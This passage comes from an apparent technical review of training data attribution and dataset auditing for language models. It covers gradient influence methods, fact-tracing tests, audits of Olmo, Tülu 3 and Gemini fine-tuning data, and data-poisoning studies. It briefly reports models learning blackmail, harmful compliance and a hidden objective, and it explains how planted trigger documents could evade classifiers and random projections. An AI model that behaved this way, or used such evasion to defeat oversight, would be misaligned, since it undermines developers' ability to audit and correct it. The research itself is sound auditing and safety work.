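Keyword search with BM25 did well throughout because a query about a function and the documents that teach it both contain the function's unusual name. A real auditor may not have such a clue. Yu and colleagues acknowledge this and call for datasets in which word overlap doesn't reliably identify the right documents.

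Some of the damage from repetition may be unavoidable for any method that estimates the effect of single documents. If 50 documents teach the same fact, deleting all of them would remove it completely, but deleting one hardly changes the model. Even accurate scores would therefore be small and hard to distinguish from errors. An auditor would face the same difficulty with planted text, because whoever planted it would probably use many copies or variations.

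### Why the evidence gets lost

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to how gradient methods add up contributions from every token in a document, even though only a few tokens state the fact.

The usual training loss makes this worse. For a token to which the model gave probability p, the loss is −log p. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, −log(p/(1 − p)), and show that the two gradients point in the same direction but differ in size:

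gradient of usual loss = (1 − p) × gradient of negative log-odds

If the model predicts a token with a probability of 0.99, the usual loss multiplies that token's gradient by 0.01. At a probability of 0.5, it multiplies the gradient by 0.5, which is 50 times as much. After fine-tuning, the model may assign a probability near 1 to the token that states the fact, so that token adds almost nothing to the document's gradient, while less predictable filler adds a lot.

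They therefore made two changes, replacing the usual loss with negative log-odds and averaging only each document's highest-scoring tokens. For plain gradient dot products on the function task, with distractors and 50 documents per fact, recall was:

| | All tokens | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Usual loss | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Across all the versions of the data, the two changes together raised recall for the six gradient methods by between 35 percentage points (TrackStar) and 72 (plain dot products).

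An auditor could use the new loss to build an index at little extra cost. Scoring the top tokens is harder, because the compressed indexes described earlier store one sum per document. Keeping a separate record for each token would multiply the reference model's storage by 1,000. The auditor could instead recompute token scores for a shortlist of documents, but a shortlist based on the sums would miss any document whose sum hid the evidence. The auditor would also have to choose how many tokens to keep, and the best number was larger for the rule task than for the function task.

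The change of loss also improved results on a retraining test. On FTRACE-TREX, an existing collection of facts from Wikipedia, Yu and colleagues deleted the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how far its accuracy fell. A larger fall means the method had found more important documents. With the largest deletions, the fall grew from 8% to 40% for TRAK with the new loss. With both changes, it grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for plain dot products. Restricting the score to the top tokens made little difference here, at most six points in either direction.

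This result is surprising given the theory, because the new scores no longer use the gradients that training used. One plausible explanation is that a document the model has fully learned has a small gradient at the end of training, however much the model learned from it earlier. TrackStar found fewer relevant documents for facts that appear in more than 10,000 documents than for less common facts. Chang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, that the model may have learned the more common facts early in training.

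### Stating a fact and changing the answer

Chang and colleagues measured how sentences that state a fact differ from sentences that change the model's answer, using 5,415 real facts and 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia. On average, 2.5 sentences stated each fact. The rank score in the table is 1 if a correct sentence always ranks first. The last column is the tail-patch score for an 8-billion-parameter model.

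| Method | Rank score | Correct sentences found in the top ten | Rise in the answer's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.592 | 77% | 0.41% |
| Gecko, a text-embedding model | 0.620 | 79% | 0.31% |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | 50% | 0.90% |
| Sentences labelled as correct | | | 0.52% |

Even the sentences labelled as stating the fact raised the answer's probability less than TrackStar's results did. Tail-patch favours gradient methods, so the true gap may be smaller, but some of TrackStar's results make sense. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, it returned a page saying that he was born in Amsterdam. For one about a man named Alemayehu who died in Addis Ababa, it returned a page about a different Alemayehu, which might have taught the model to associate the name with Ethiopia. Other results were irrelevant, such as the top document for the city where Cadillac was founded,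 which described a podcast about games and comics.

Benchmarks also give conflicting results on how good keyword search is. *DATE-LM* (2025) compares methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and tracing facts. No method was best at everything, and simple alternatives that don't estimate influence were sometimes good enough. The results also depended on details of the tests. According to Yu and colleagues, the keyword search method BM25 beats gradient methods in Chang and colleagues' tests but trails them in *DATE-LM*, whose fact-tracing test is designed to reduce the advantage of matching words. They point out that these benchmarks differ in several ways at once, so it's impossible to tell why the results conflict.

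Schoenegger and Roth (2026) compared methods with one another in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*. They fine-tuned seven models of up to 8 billion parameters on five tasks and had 12 methods score 1,000 documents for each combination of model and task. The methods used gradients, the model's internal activations, embeddings from a separate model, or shared words. Rank correlations between these families were low, and negligible between gradients and embeddings.

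Schoenegger and Roth also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two random documents another method would rank higher. Guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods came from the same family. Between families, it exceeded 65% only for word overlap and embeddings. These figures may overstate agreement, because they fitted the predictor separately for each query, and the predictor could reverse a ranking if that improved accuracy.

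Without retraining or planted answers, these comparisons can't show which method is right. But because different families of methods rank different documents highly, using keyword search or embeddings to pick candidates for a gradient method could miss documents that the gradient method would have ranked highly. Schoenegger and Roth recommend choosing a substitute from the same family. An index of a smaller model's gradients would fit that advice, although they didn't test one.

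### Comparing the tests and scaling them up

The retraining tests and the invented-fact tests gave some of the same results. EK-FAC did better than the compressed gradient methods in both, except for TRAK when each invented fact had only one document. Plain dot products with the usual loss and comparisons of the model's final activations did badly in both.

But a good LDS doesn't guarantee that a method can find the documents behind a particular answer. LoGra's large index reached almost 80% of EK-FAC's LDS on GPT-2, yet LoGra's recall on invented functions never exceeded 0.35. Differences in models and data could explain some of this, but the tests also measure different things. A method can get a high LDS by estimating the combined effect of thousands of documents, even if it is wrong about most of them individually. Recall depends only on which documents the method ranks highest.

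Yu and colleagues' comparison didn't include the newest compression methods, LoRIF and EOGP. Heo and colleagues tested both against retraining, but they developed EOGP, so their comparison isn't independent.

Nobody has run either kind of test at frontier scale. For LDS, the reason is cost. Li and colleagues' procedure takes 500 training runs, each on half the data, which would cost $4.5 billion for the reference model. Even for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, like the smaller Olmo 3, the procedure would take about five times as much compute as training the reference model once.

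Testing with invented facts would be much cheaper, because a developer could add them to the corpus before a training run it had already planned. The main expense would be the gradient pass over the whole corpus, at about $11 million or more for the reference model. The developer would also have to release a model that has learned some invented facts, or pay to train a separate one. Chang and colleagues came closest to this scale by tracing real facts through 160 billion tokens, less than 1% of the reference corpus. A developer could start by planting invented facts in the post-training data, where a gradient pass would cost about $40,000.

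## Audits of real models and what they found

Researchers have also audited models trained on ordinary data, where nobody knows in advance which documents caused a behaviour. They test whether they have identified the right documents by changing the data and retraining, or by removing the influence of the suspected documents from the trained model.

### Social reasoning in Olmo 3

In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) asked which kinds of web text help the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reason about people. They used the same sample as the Capabilibara project, about 0.45% of the corpus, sorted into 576 bins by topic and format. They used TrackStar to score every document in the sample against four multiple-choice tests. SocialIQA covers everyday social situations, and the other three cover scientific reasoning, knowledge of the social sciences,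 and knowledge of science and technology.

The scores of single documents were too noisy to interpret, so the researchers averaged them within each bin. If the errors in 10,000 scores are independent, the average score has an error 100 times smaller than a single score does. But averaging doesn't remove an error that all the documents in a bin share. For example, a bin of questions and answers might score highly just because the test has the same format.

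*Capability Provenance in Language Models* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of the study, reports that SocialIQA's scores across the bins correlated at most 0.22 with those of the other three tests, which correlated with one another at 0.76 or more. Technical documentation scored highest for those three tests, while literature, social life and customer support scored high for SocialIQA. The scores are averages per document, and the largest bin holds over 100,000 times as much as the smallest, so the scores don't show how much each kind of text contributed in total.

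To test the scores, the researchers had the model unlearn the top-scoring documents in each of 24 topics. Unlearning trains a finished model to get worse at predicting chosen documents while keeping its general ability, and it takes far less compute than retraining. Unlearning the top-scoring documents lowered SocialIQA accuracy by 1.6 percentage points more than unlearning random documents on the same topics. On the two knowledge tests, the difference was about 0.2 points, within the margin of error. On scientific reasoning, unlearning the top-scoring documents reduced performance slightly less than unlearning random ones.

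The intervention therefore clearly supported the scores for only one of the four tests. One possible reason is that the sample left out the corpus's code, mathematics and Wikipedia articles, because the classifiers that sort documents into bins work only on web-style text. Unlearning is also weaker evidence than retraining. Matlin and colleagues note in their paper on steering pretraining that a model can recover a suppressed behaviour by learning from other facts, and that unlearning can damage related knowledge.

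The project's 37,000 H200-hours covered classifying the corpus and running the unlearning experiments as well as computing the scores.

### Toxic tokens in web text

Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) audited a whole training set, though a small one, in *IF-GUIDE*. They trained a 160-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of web pages, then used EK-FAC to score every document by how much it made toxic answers more likely. Deleting the top-scoring 10% of documents cut toxicity by at most 10%.

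Documents often scored highly because of punctuation and common words like "the", which have nothing to do with toxicity. Giving each document a single score also hid short toxic passages in otherwise harmless pages. Coalson and colleagues made the scores more specific in three steps:

1. Subtract the average gradient of harmless answers from that of toxic ones, so that whatever they have in common cancels out.
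2. Score every token separately and keep the top 1%.
3. Start with the documents that have the most high-scoring tokens, and select those tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to a limit of 2% of the training text.

Matlin and colleagues then trained new models with a penalty for predicting the selected tokens. They reported a four- to tenfold reduction in toxicity in models with up to 1 billion parameters, without an unusual loss of fluency.

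This shows that the selected tokens are useful for reducing toxicity, but it is weaker evidence that they caused the toxicity. A penalty teaches the model to avoid toxic words, including words it could have learned from text that nobody selected. Matlin and colleagues also note that the study leaves open whether a token classifier that needs little compute would have done as well, once the compute for influence scores is counted.

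Scoring the billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter Llama model would take 145 hours on an H100. Using lower precision and the 160-million-parameter model cut this to 7.5 hours, and the smaller model's selections still worked for larger models. At the faster rate, running one set of queries over the reference model's corpus would take 150,000 H100-hours, or 1.7% of the compute used for training.

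### Refusals in preference data

Post-training data is small enough to examine in full. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally, traced a fault that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 2 developed while training on preference data, which consists of pairs of better and worse answers. The model refused harmful requests before this stage, but afterwards it often complied if the request included a formatting instruction, such as a 50-word limit.

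Goodfire collected 150 requests that the earlier model refused and the later one answered. For each request, it subtracted the activations for the refusal from those for the harmful answer, then averaged the differences to get a direction. For each of the 378,000 preference pairs, it also subtracted the rejected answer's activations from the accepted answer's. In most of the pairs that best matched the direction, the accepted answer complied with an unpleasant request and the rejected answer refused.

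Deleting the top 30,000 pairs, about 8% of the data, and repeating the preference training cut harmful answers by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut harmful answers by 78% but made the model slightly worse at mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the dataset, and deleting everything from the four worst cut harmful answers by 84%. A gradient method and a language-model judge also found pairs responsible for the harmful answers. Both did better than the probe when the fewest pairs were deleted, but the probe was best overall.

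Goodfire reports that scoring the dataset took 12 H100-hours with the probe and 128 with the gradient method, while the judge cost $500. These figures don't include building the probe. To find its 150 examples, Goodfire started with 8,000 requests and sampled 100 answers to each request from each of the two versions of the model, both with and without the formatting instruction. That produced about 3.2 million answers, and another model scored each one.

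Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026) examined Olmo 3's preference dataset of about 260,000 pairs before training. It used features of the model's activations to predict which behaviours the data would strengthen, and the predictions accounted for 90% of the variation in what models learned. One group of pairs rewarded fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a behaviour developers would be unlikely to test for. Models trained on the data readily wrote such stories.

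Goodfire couldn't always remove a behaviour after finding the data responsible for it. It traced some of the model's compliance with harmful requests to particular pairs and could undo it while keeping the general improvement from training. But it only partly reduced the model's tendency to invent web links for sensitive questions, and it couldn't fully remove a tendency to flatter people who asked nonsensical physics questions. Goodfire sells software based on this method, and nobody outside the company seems to have repeated these experiments. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) says the work was possible because it had published the individual answers and the model's intermediate versions.

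### Odd habits from fine-tuning data

*Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces TURF, a tool that traces a model's odd answers to its training data without using gradients or activations. The team applied it to the 940,000 fine-tuning examples of Tülu 3, an open model based on Llama 3.1. A language model first writes ten short descriptions of every prompt and ten of every answer, such as "uses formal vocabulary" or "provides code examples". To trace an odd answer, TURF finds the 1,000 most similar answer descriptions in the training data, then counts which kinds of prompt appear with them most often.

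Tülu 3 sometimes writes code when asked an ordinary question in very formal language. TURF connected this to coding datasets with formally worded prompts. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the fine-tuning data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 also misattributes other companies' models to Ai2, its own developer, apparently because 220 training examples identify Ai2 as its maker.

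These findings are correlations, but the researchers tested another case by retraining models. When asked when Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod, Tülu 3 wrongly replies that he didn't. About 250 training examples correct false claims of this form, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. Models trained on fewer of these corrections, or on more examples about real inventions, were less likely to deny real inventions. The retraining didn't include full reinforcement learning, which can strengthen or weaken behaviors learned in fine-tuning.

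Murray and colleagues found similar errors in models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, said that 5 + 8 = 13 was incorrect and then gave 13 as the correct answer. The researchers could trace such errors to training data only in Tülu 3, whose data is public.

### Safety lost through harmless-looking examples

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even if none of the examples look harmful, so a search for harmful content may miss the cause. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) looked for the examples responsible using a simplified version of LoRIF. They kept its compressed gradients but left out the curvature adjustment and used only the top four blocks of layers. With a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, they processed all 939,343 of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples in about an hour on eight H100s, which would cost about $16 at $2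 per GPU-hour.

They compared each example with about 43,000 unsafe answers from another dataset, deleted the 20% whose gradients best matched those of the unsafe answers, and fine-tuned three small models on the rest. The table gives the share of automated attacks that got a harmful answer, averaged over three training runs.

| Model | All the data | Filtered by a language-model judge | Filtered by gradients |
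|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3, 1.7 billion parameters | 47.7% | 47.3% | 37% |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion parameters | 38% | 39% | 30% |
| Olmo 2, 1 billion parameters | 48% | 46% | 41% |

The gradient filter also worked better than random deletion, so the gradients revealed something that the judge missed when reading the text. The models kept most of their other abilities, but at least 30% of the attacks still worked.

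This worked without a curvature adjustment, which is surprising because plain dot products did badly in the controlled tests. Deleting 188,000 examples at once may be an easier task, because the filter only has to be right more often than chance.

Reddy and colleagues also tested whether gradients can connect texts that don't resemble each other. Models trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code gave harmful answers on unrelated subjects. The researchers compared the gradients of those answers with the gradients of the insecure examples and of 6,000 secure ones. If one insecure and one secure example are picked at random, the insecure one has the higher score 87% of the time for a Mistral model but only 60% for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%.

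The deleted Tülu 3 examples included more failed attempts to run code and more arithmetic word problems. Reddy and colleagues don't claim that these features cause unsafe behaviour, and they haven't tested deleting only the examples that have them.

### When filtering does no better than chance

In 2026, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven broad habits that Olmo 3 shows after fine-tuning, including heavy use of bold text, presenting both sides of an issue, and telling people their feelings are valid. They fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the original fine-tuning data. They then ranked these examples with a language-model judge, probes, activation comparisons and EK-FAC, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and trained again.

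For most of the habits, none of the methods did better than deleting random examples. Only about 0.2% of the examples combine "valid" with words like "feelings" or "concern", but deleting the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible for the phrase "your feelings are valid" didn't make the model say it less often. Removing all bold formatting from the training data didn't reduce the share of the model's answers that used bold. The exception was refusal of harmful requests, which filtering did reduce.

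Poor ranking methods could explain these failures, so Rosser and Lee also tried the methods on a problem with a known cause. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model broadly misaligned, with 6,000 harmless conversations. Each method then chose 6,000 examples to delete.

| How they chose the deleted examples | Share that were risky advice | Misaligned answers after retraining |
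|---|---|---|
| No deletion | | 18.7% |
| At random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| Comparison of activations | 68% | 6.1% |
| Probe | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language-model judge | 97% | 0% |

The judge and the probe worked well here, so their failure on the broad habits probably has more to do with the habits than with the methods. EK-FAC did only slightly better than random deletion even when the cause was known, so the same reasoning doesn't apply to it.

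Rosser and Lee's best explanation is that fine-tuning mostly brings out habits the model already has. Models they fine-tuned only on coding problems still leaned liberal and presented both sides. Olmo 3's mid-training data includes instructions and worked reasoning, so the model may already have learned how an assistant behaves, and almost any fine-tuning data could then make it behave that way. Refusal, however, didn't increase after training on coding or reasoning problems alone. It did increase when Rosser and Lee supplemented the coding data with the examples most associated with refusal.

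However, their model was only a rough imitation of the published Olmo 3. They trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model, and only about half of their model's answers were usable as an assistant's replies, compared with 98% for Olmo 3. Attribution might work better on the full dataset.

### Deleting answers and replacing them

Google found a similar problem in its own models. Developers often train a new model on example answers written by an existing one, the teacher. This supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can also pass on the teacher's traits. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* (2026) examined traits that Gemini 3 Flash seemed to have acquired this way, including doubting that the year was really 2026 and resorting to blackmail in a contrived test scenario.

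The researchers fine-tuned Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's data. It acquired both traits when the answers came from a newer Gemini model, but mostly didn't when they were the answers that had trained Olmo 3 or came from two other Chinese models. The teacher model's answers were therefore the main cause of the traits.

They then looked for the part of the data that caused these behaviors. Among the 10,000 prompts, 734 led to answers that mentioned a date, and 540 led to role-play. Replacing Gemini's answers to the date prompts with Olmo's removed the doubt about the year, and doing the same for the role-play prompts removed the blackmail. Deleting the prompts instead had almost no effect.

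Replacing an answer differs from deleting it because the replacement shows the model another way to behave. After a deletion, the model has no example of how to treat dates, so it can fall back on whatever behavior fits the remaining Gemini answers. Google DeepMind couldn't tell whether the model infers a general character from those answers or learns from milder examples that the filter missed.

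*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced this with open models. After fine-tuning on answers from Google's Gemma 4, an Nvidia model blackmailed someone in 26% of trials of a similar scenario, up from 5%. Deleting the 844 role-play prompts, about 4% of the data, left the rate at 26%. Replacing the answers to those prompts with answers from a model that rarely blackmailed lowered it to 9%.

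The causes of a model's behavior can be even harder to find. Conmy trained a Llama model on 20,000 answers from a Qwen model that often denies facts embarrassing to the Chinese government. A classifier found only four answers on sensitive Chinese topics. When trained without those four, the Llama model still denied about 35% of the documented facts in a test, compared with 1% before training. When Conmy instead added 660 prompts about China with honest answers, the rate fell to about 5%.

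Anthropic has shown that one model can pass a trait to another through data with no visible connection to that trait. A model trained on number sequences from a teacher model with a preference for owls developed a stronger preference for owls. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* notes that ordinary audits of the data wouldn't catch such a signal. The effect occurs mainly when both models start from the same parameters, so it probably doesn't explain Google DeepMind's and Conmy's results.

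### Narrow and diffuse causes

Whether deletion works depends on how many examples support a behaviour and how many the model needs to learn it. Suppose a training set has 25,000 examples, and the model learns a habit if at least 1,000 of them support it. If 1,500 examples support the habit, a perfect ranking can remove them all by deleting 10% of the data. Deleting a random 10% would leave about 1,350, enough for the model to learn the habit. But if 10,000 examples support it, deleting even a perfectly chosen 25% of the data leaves 3,750, and the model still learns it.

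In the second case, as with the most repeated invented facts, each example has so little effect on its own that even accurate attribution scores can be useless for filtering. A filter can therefore fail even when its scores are right, and an auditor who finds no influential documents can't rule out the data as the source of the behaviour.

The successful audits mostly involved narrow causes. Tülu 3's denials came largely from a few hundred examples with the same wording, and the harmful compliance in Olmo 2 came from preference pairs that directly rewarded it. The audits also overlap in the behaviour they cover. Goodfire and Reddy et al. both worked on refusal of harmful requests, which was the only behaviour that Rosser and Lee could filter. There is much less evidence that attribution can remove a tone, a political leaning or a general attitude.

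Deleting training examples of a behaviour sometimes only partly removes it. In *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, researchers deleted answers that began with the main conclusion and retrained a model, but its use of that structure fell only from 52% to 41%.

If a model learned a habit in pretraining or mid-training, an audit of its fine-tuning data can find examples that resemble the habit but not the ones that taught it. Rosser and Lee tested this by starting from a version of Olmo 3 without mid-training. Filtering then worked somewhat better, especially for statements about valid feelings, but the habits were still hard to remove.

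### What frontier developers have published

Anthropic tested the value of access to training data in a 2025 auditing game. It trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data all found the objective. The fourth team could only prompt the model and failed. The game doesn't show how much of the difference came from the data, because the successful teams also had the parameters.

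Developers of frontier models have published some work on their own data, including Google DeepMind's experiments on Gemini and Anthropic's scan for text about weapons. But no developer appears to have published an audit that computed a gradient for every document in a frontier model's training corpus. Chang and colleagues' TrackStar index covered a whole pretraining corpus, but a far smaller one.

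Developers may have done more auditing in private. According to Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack to trace social reasoning* (2026), tracing a capability through an entire training dataset has "mostly happened inside large labs" that keep their data private. Ai2 doesn't name the labs or describe their results.

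## Which guarantees reach the questions that labs and auditors ask

An author who suspects that a developer trained a model on their novel wants to know whether it did. A regulator worried about planted text wants assurance that there is too little of it to matter, and a developer with a misbehaving model wants to know what to change. The guarantees available for these answers differ a lot in strength.

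| Question | A satisfying answer | Guarantee available | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | Number and location of copies of a work | Exact counts for strings | Paraphrases, translations, text outside the index |
| Absence | "Fewer than N such documents, with 95% confidence" | Exact sampling error; estimated recall for a scan | Documents that the reader or classifier can't recognise |
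| Contribution | Ranked list of documents behind an answer | Bounded gap between compressed and full influence scores | Weak influences, unusual queries, real effect of retraining |
| Removal | Forecast of the model's behaviour without certain documents | A bound that holds only if training is "stable" | Tested only on a tiny model; otherwise requires retraining |
| Share | Percentage with a margin of error | Exact count or sampling error for share of text | Share of influence on the model |

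### Presence

A rights holder needs more than one matching sentence to show that the corpus contains a book, because reviews and forum posts quote books. If an auditor searches for all 5,000 sentences of a novel, a handful of matches suggests quotation, while 4,500 suggest a complete copy. Differences in punctuation would hide some matches but probably not all of them.

Without an index, an outsider can only test the model, for instance by checking whether it predicts the novel's text unusually well. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cites work arguing that such tests can't reliably show whether a model, especially a large one, was trained on a particular record.

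### Absence

An auditor might be able to show that a corpus of 20 billion documents contains too little harmful material to have an effect, though nobody can promise that it contains none. The best evidence on how much it takes to have an effect comes from an October 2025 study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They tried to make the models write gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared, by planting documents that each contained some ordinary text, then the trigger, then several hundred random tokens. Planting 100 documents didn't work, but planting 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as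 the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training tokens.

The reference model trains on 77 times as many tokens as the largest of these models, and Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviours. The study also didn't test whether the behaviour would survive realistic post-training. There is some evidence that post-training weakens the effects of poisoning. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted text in public discussions to make models favour one entity over another. After fine-tuning, models with around a billion parameters kept less than 15% of the resulting shift in preference, compared with about 40% for a model with 65 million.

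Suppose that 250 documents would be enough, and an auditor wants to rule out that many by sampling. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains none of them is about

e^(−250n / 20 billion)

This falls to 5% when n is 240 million, or 1.2% of the corpus. A sample of that size would contain three planted documents on average.

The auditor then has to recognise the harmful documents. Nobody can read 240 million documents, so a classifier has to do it. If it wrongly flags one harmless document in a million, it would raise 240 false alarms, or 20,000 over the whole corpus. One person spending a minute on each could check those 20,000 in about two months. At a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, the whole corpus would produce 20 million, and checking them would take about 170 years of full-time work. Low rates are also hard to demonstrate. To show with 95% confidence that the rate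 is below one in a million, a developer would have to run the classifier over three million harmless documents without a single alarm.

If a classifier exists, sampling has little advantage over a full scan, which would cost at most a few hundred thousand dollars. Sampling makes more sense when each document needs slow inspection by a large model.

### Documents written to be missed

An auditor only has to find one of the 250 planted documents to start looking for the others, but a classifier that catches 90% of harmful documents could still miss them all. Someone who plants documents will probably write them in the same style or from the same template, so the classifier may well catch either all of them or none. The chance of missing all 250 would be 1 in 10^250 only if the errors were independent.

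A classifier can miss all 250 documents without visibly changing its average error rate. EOGP's theorem and the linear datamodeling score have the same limitation because they also rely on averages. The average error rate also measures performance on ordinary documents, while an attacker looks for the documents on which the classifier does worst.

The planted text may not resemble the behaviour it causes. Souly and colleagues cite an experiment by Bouaziz and colleagues, who optimised training text so that a model learned particular responses to prompts that never appeared in the corpus. They conclude that defenders can't rely on data filtering alone.

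Anthropic points out that defenders have one advantage, which is that attackers must write their documents before defenders decide how to inspect them. To keep this advantage, a developer could wait until the corpus is collected before training a new classifier and choosing the random projection for a gradient index. The usual guarantees for random projection hold for gradients that nobody designed with the projection in mind. An attacker who knew the projection in advance could try to write documents whose gradients it would shrink to almost zero.

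### Contribution

A developer investigating a bad answer wants a ranked list of the documents that contributed most to it. The theorems on random projection bound how far compressed scores can differ from full influence scores, but for most documents that bound is larger than the score itself. The developer therefore still needs to test whether the documents at the top of the list contributed to the answer.

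Matlin and colleagues distinguish between the claims an auditor might base on such a list. Finding that the top documents share a readable pattern, such as a question-and-answer format, doesn't show that the model learned from that pattern. Even if changing the data improves the model, the explanation that motivated the change could still be wrong.

An auditor will also usually choose each query after seeing the results of the last one, which can weaken the guarantees for sketches. The sketch in an earlier example adds two numbers, so it turns (1, −1), and anything else in that direction, into 0. Someone who knows nothing about the sketch is unlikely to pick that direction. But if they try (1, 0) and (0, 1) and get 1 both times, they can work out that (1, −1) will give 0.

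Hardt and Woodruff (2012), in *How Robust are Linear Sketches to Adaptive Inputs?*, proved that this is a general problem. For any linear sketch that estimates the length of a vector, someone who chooses inputs in response to earlier answers can find inputs that it gets badly wrong, and the number of inputs needed grows only polynomially with the sketch's size. Later work gives more precise limits for a sketch of k numbers:

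- If someone fixes the queries in advance, the sketch can answer a number that grows exponentially with k.
- If they choose queries adaptively, a standard random sketch stays accurate for a number proportional to k, according to *The Adversarial Robustness of Sketching and Streaming Algorithms* (2026).
- Known defences raise the adaptive limit to about k². Cohen (2026), in *No Escape from the Quadratic Barrier*, proves that no defence can do much better.

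Each TrackStar record has 65,536 numbers, so k² is about 4 billion. An auditor who asks a few thousand questions would be far below either adaptive limit. But these results are for estimating lengths, and nobody seems to have proved the equivalent for influence scores.

Honest auditors also face a milder version of the problem. If they reword a query 50 times and keep the version with the most striking result, they favour wordings for which the sketching errors happen to be large. An easy remedy that takes little compute is to recompute the full gradients of the top-ranked documents, which exposes false matches.

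The theorem on damped influence scores covers all queries within the span of the training gradients at once, so choosing queries adaptively would no longer matter if the sketch were large enough for the theorem to apply. In the earlier example, that required records about 15 times the size of TrackStar's.

### Removal

Someone deciding whether to delete a group of documents needs to predict how the model would behave without them. The usual method adds up the documents' influence scores. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, point out that the true effects needn't add up this way. The scores are additive because influence functions approximate every effect as a straight line.

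Suppose that deleting any one of 100 similar documents moves a parameter by 1, and that moving it by s raises the model's error on a query by

s + 0.05 s²

Deleting one document raises the error by 1.05. The influence function uses only the first term, which gives 1 for one document and 100 for a group of 100. If the shifts add up, deleting the whole group raises the error by 100 + 500 = 600. The documents' effects can also offset each other, in which case the influence function's sum may be too high.

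The sum can still be useful for comparing groups. In *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019) deleted groups containing 0.25% to 25% of the training data and retrained simple logistic regression models. The predicted effects were usually too small but ranked the groups well, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.99. The paper also gives counterexamples where this doesn't hold.

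It seems to hold less well for neural networks. Heo, Yun and colleagues tested groups of very similar examples on models ranging from logistic regression to a small image classifier. In the harder tests, the ordinary sum barely correlated with the results of retraining. Their method adds a second term, like the 0.05 s² above, which raised the correlation by up to 0.67. The program can compute this term from the group's combined effect on the parameters, without comparing every pair of documents.

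They also used both methods to choose 5% of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The average result across seven tasks was 57 for the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores, 63 for random examples, and 67 for examples chosen with the interaction term. The examples with the highest ordinary scores probably did worse than random ones because they repeated one another.

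None of this gives a proven error bound for deletion. *How to sketch a learning algorithm* (Gunn, 2026) comes closest. Gunn treats the finished model as a function of the weight each document gets in training. Influence functions keep only the first derivative of this function, whereas Gunn also keeps higher derivatives, which capture how documents interact. There are far too many of these to store individually, so the method trains the model repeatedly, each time recording how the result would change if all the documents' weights shifted in one random direction. It can then combine these records to predict the effect of deleting a particular set of documents.

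The method needs roughly 1/ε² times the compute of training to predict a result to within ε. For the reference model and an error of 0.1, that is 100 training runs, or $1.8 billion, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors. The records would take up about 20 terabytes, the size of 100 models. Retraining for each set of documents would cost less unless the auditor had more than 100 sets to test.

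The bound also assumes what Gunn calls stability, meaning that the higher derivatives shrink quickly. Gunn checked this only on microgpt, a tiny language model. The weakest form of the assumption covers only a small, fixed number of deletions, and larger groups require a stronger form. The failure probability applies to each prediction separately, so the guarantee may not hold when auditors choose questions based on earlier answers.

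### Share

A developer that recorded the source of every document can calculate each source's share of the text. An auditor can also estimate these shares from a random sample, but small shares require large samples. To estimate a publisher's share of 0.001% to within about a tenth of its value, an auditor needs around 10 million random documents, which would include about 100 from that publisher.

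If publishers want payment in proportion to their influence on the model, their share of the training text isn't enough to calculate it, and adding up influence scores can give absurd results. For example, if the only two sources have total scores of 10 and −8 for an answer, the overall total is 2, so their shares are 500% and −400%.

Measuring each source's contribution separately can also miss group effects. If two newspapers publish the same agency story, each one's measured contribution may be zero, because the model can learn the story from the other. More accurate attribution wouldn't settle how to divide the credit, so the parties would have to agree on a rule, such as splitting it equally.

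### Proving which corpus the developer used

All these answers assume that the auditor has the corpus the model was trained on. A dishonest developer could index a clean version and train on a different one.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggested requiring developers to commit to their training data and settings at the start of training. A developer could do this by publishing a hash, a short fingerprint of the data that changes if anyone alters a single character. An auditor could later check that the indexed text has the same hash, but a match wouldn't show that the developer trained on that text.

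Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call a procedure that would show this a proof of training data. In their version, the developer gives the auditor the data, the code and copies of the model saved throughout training. The auditor then makes three kinds of checks:

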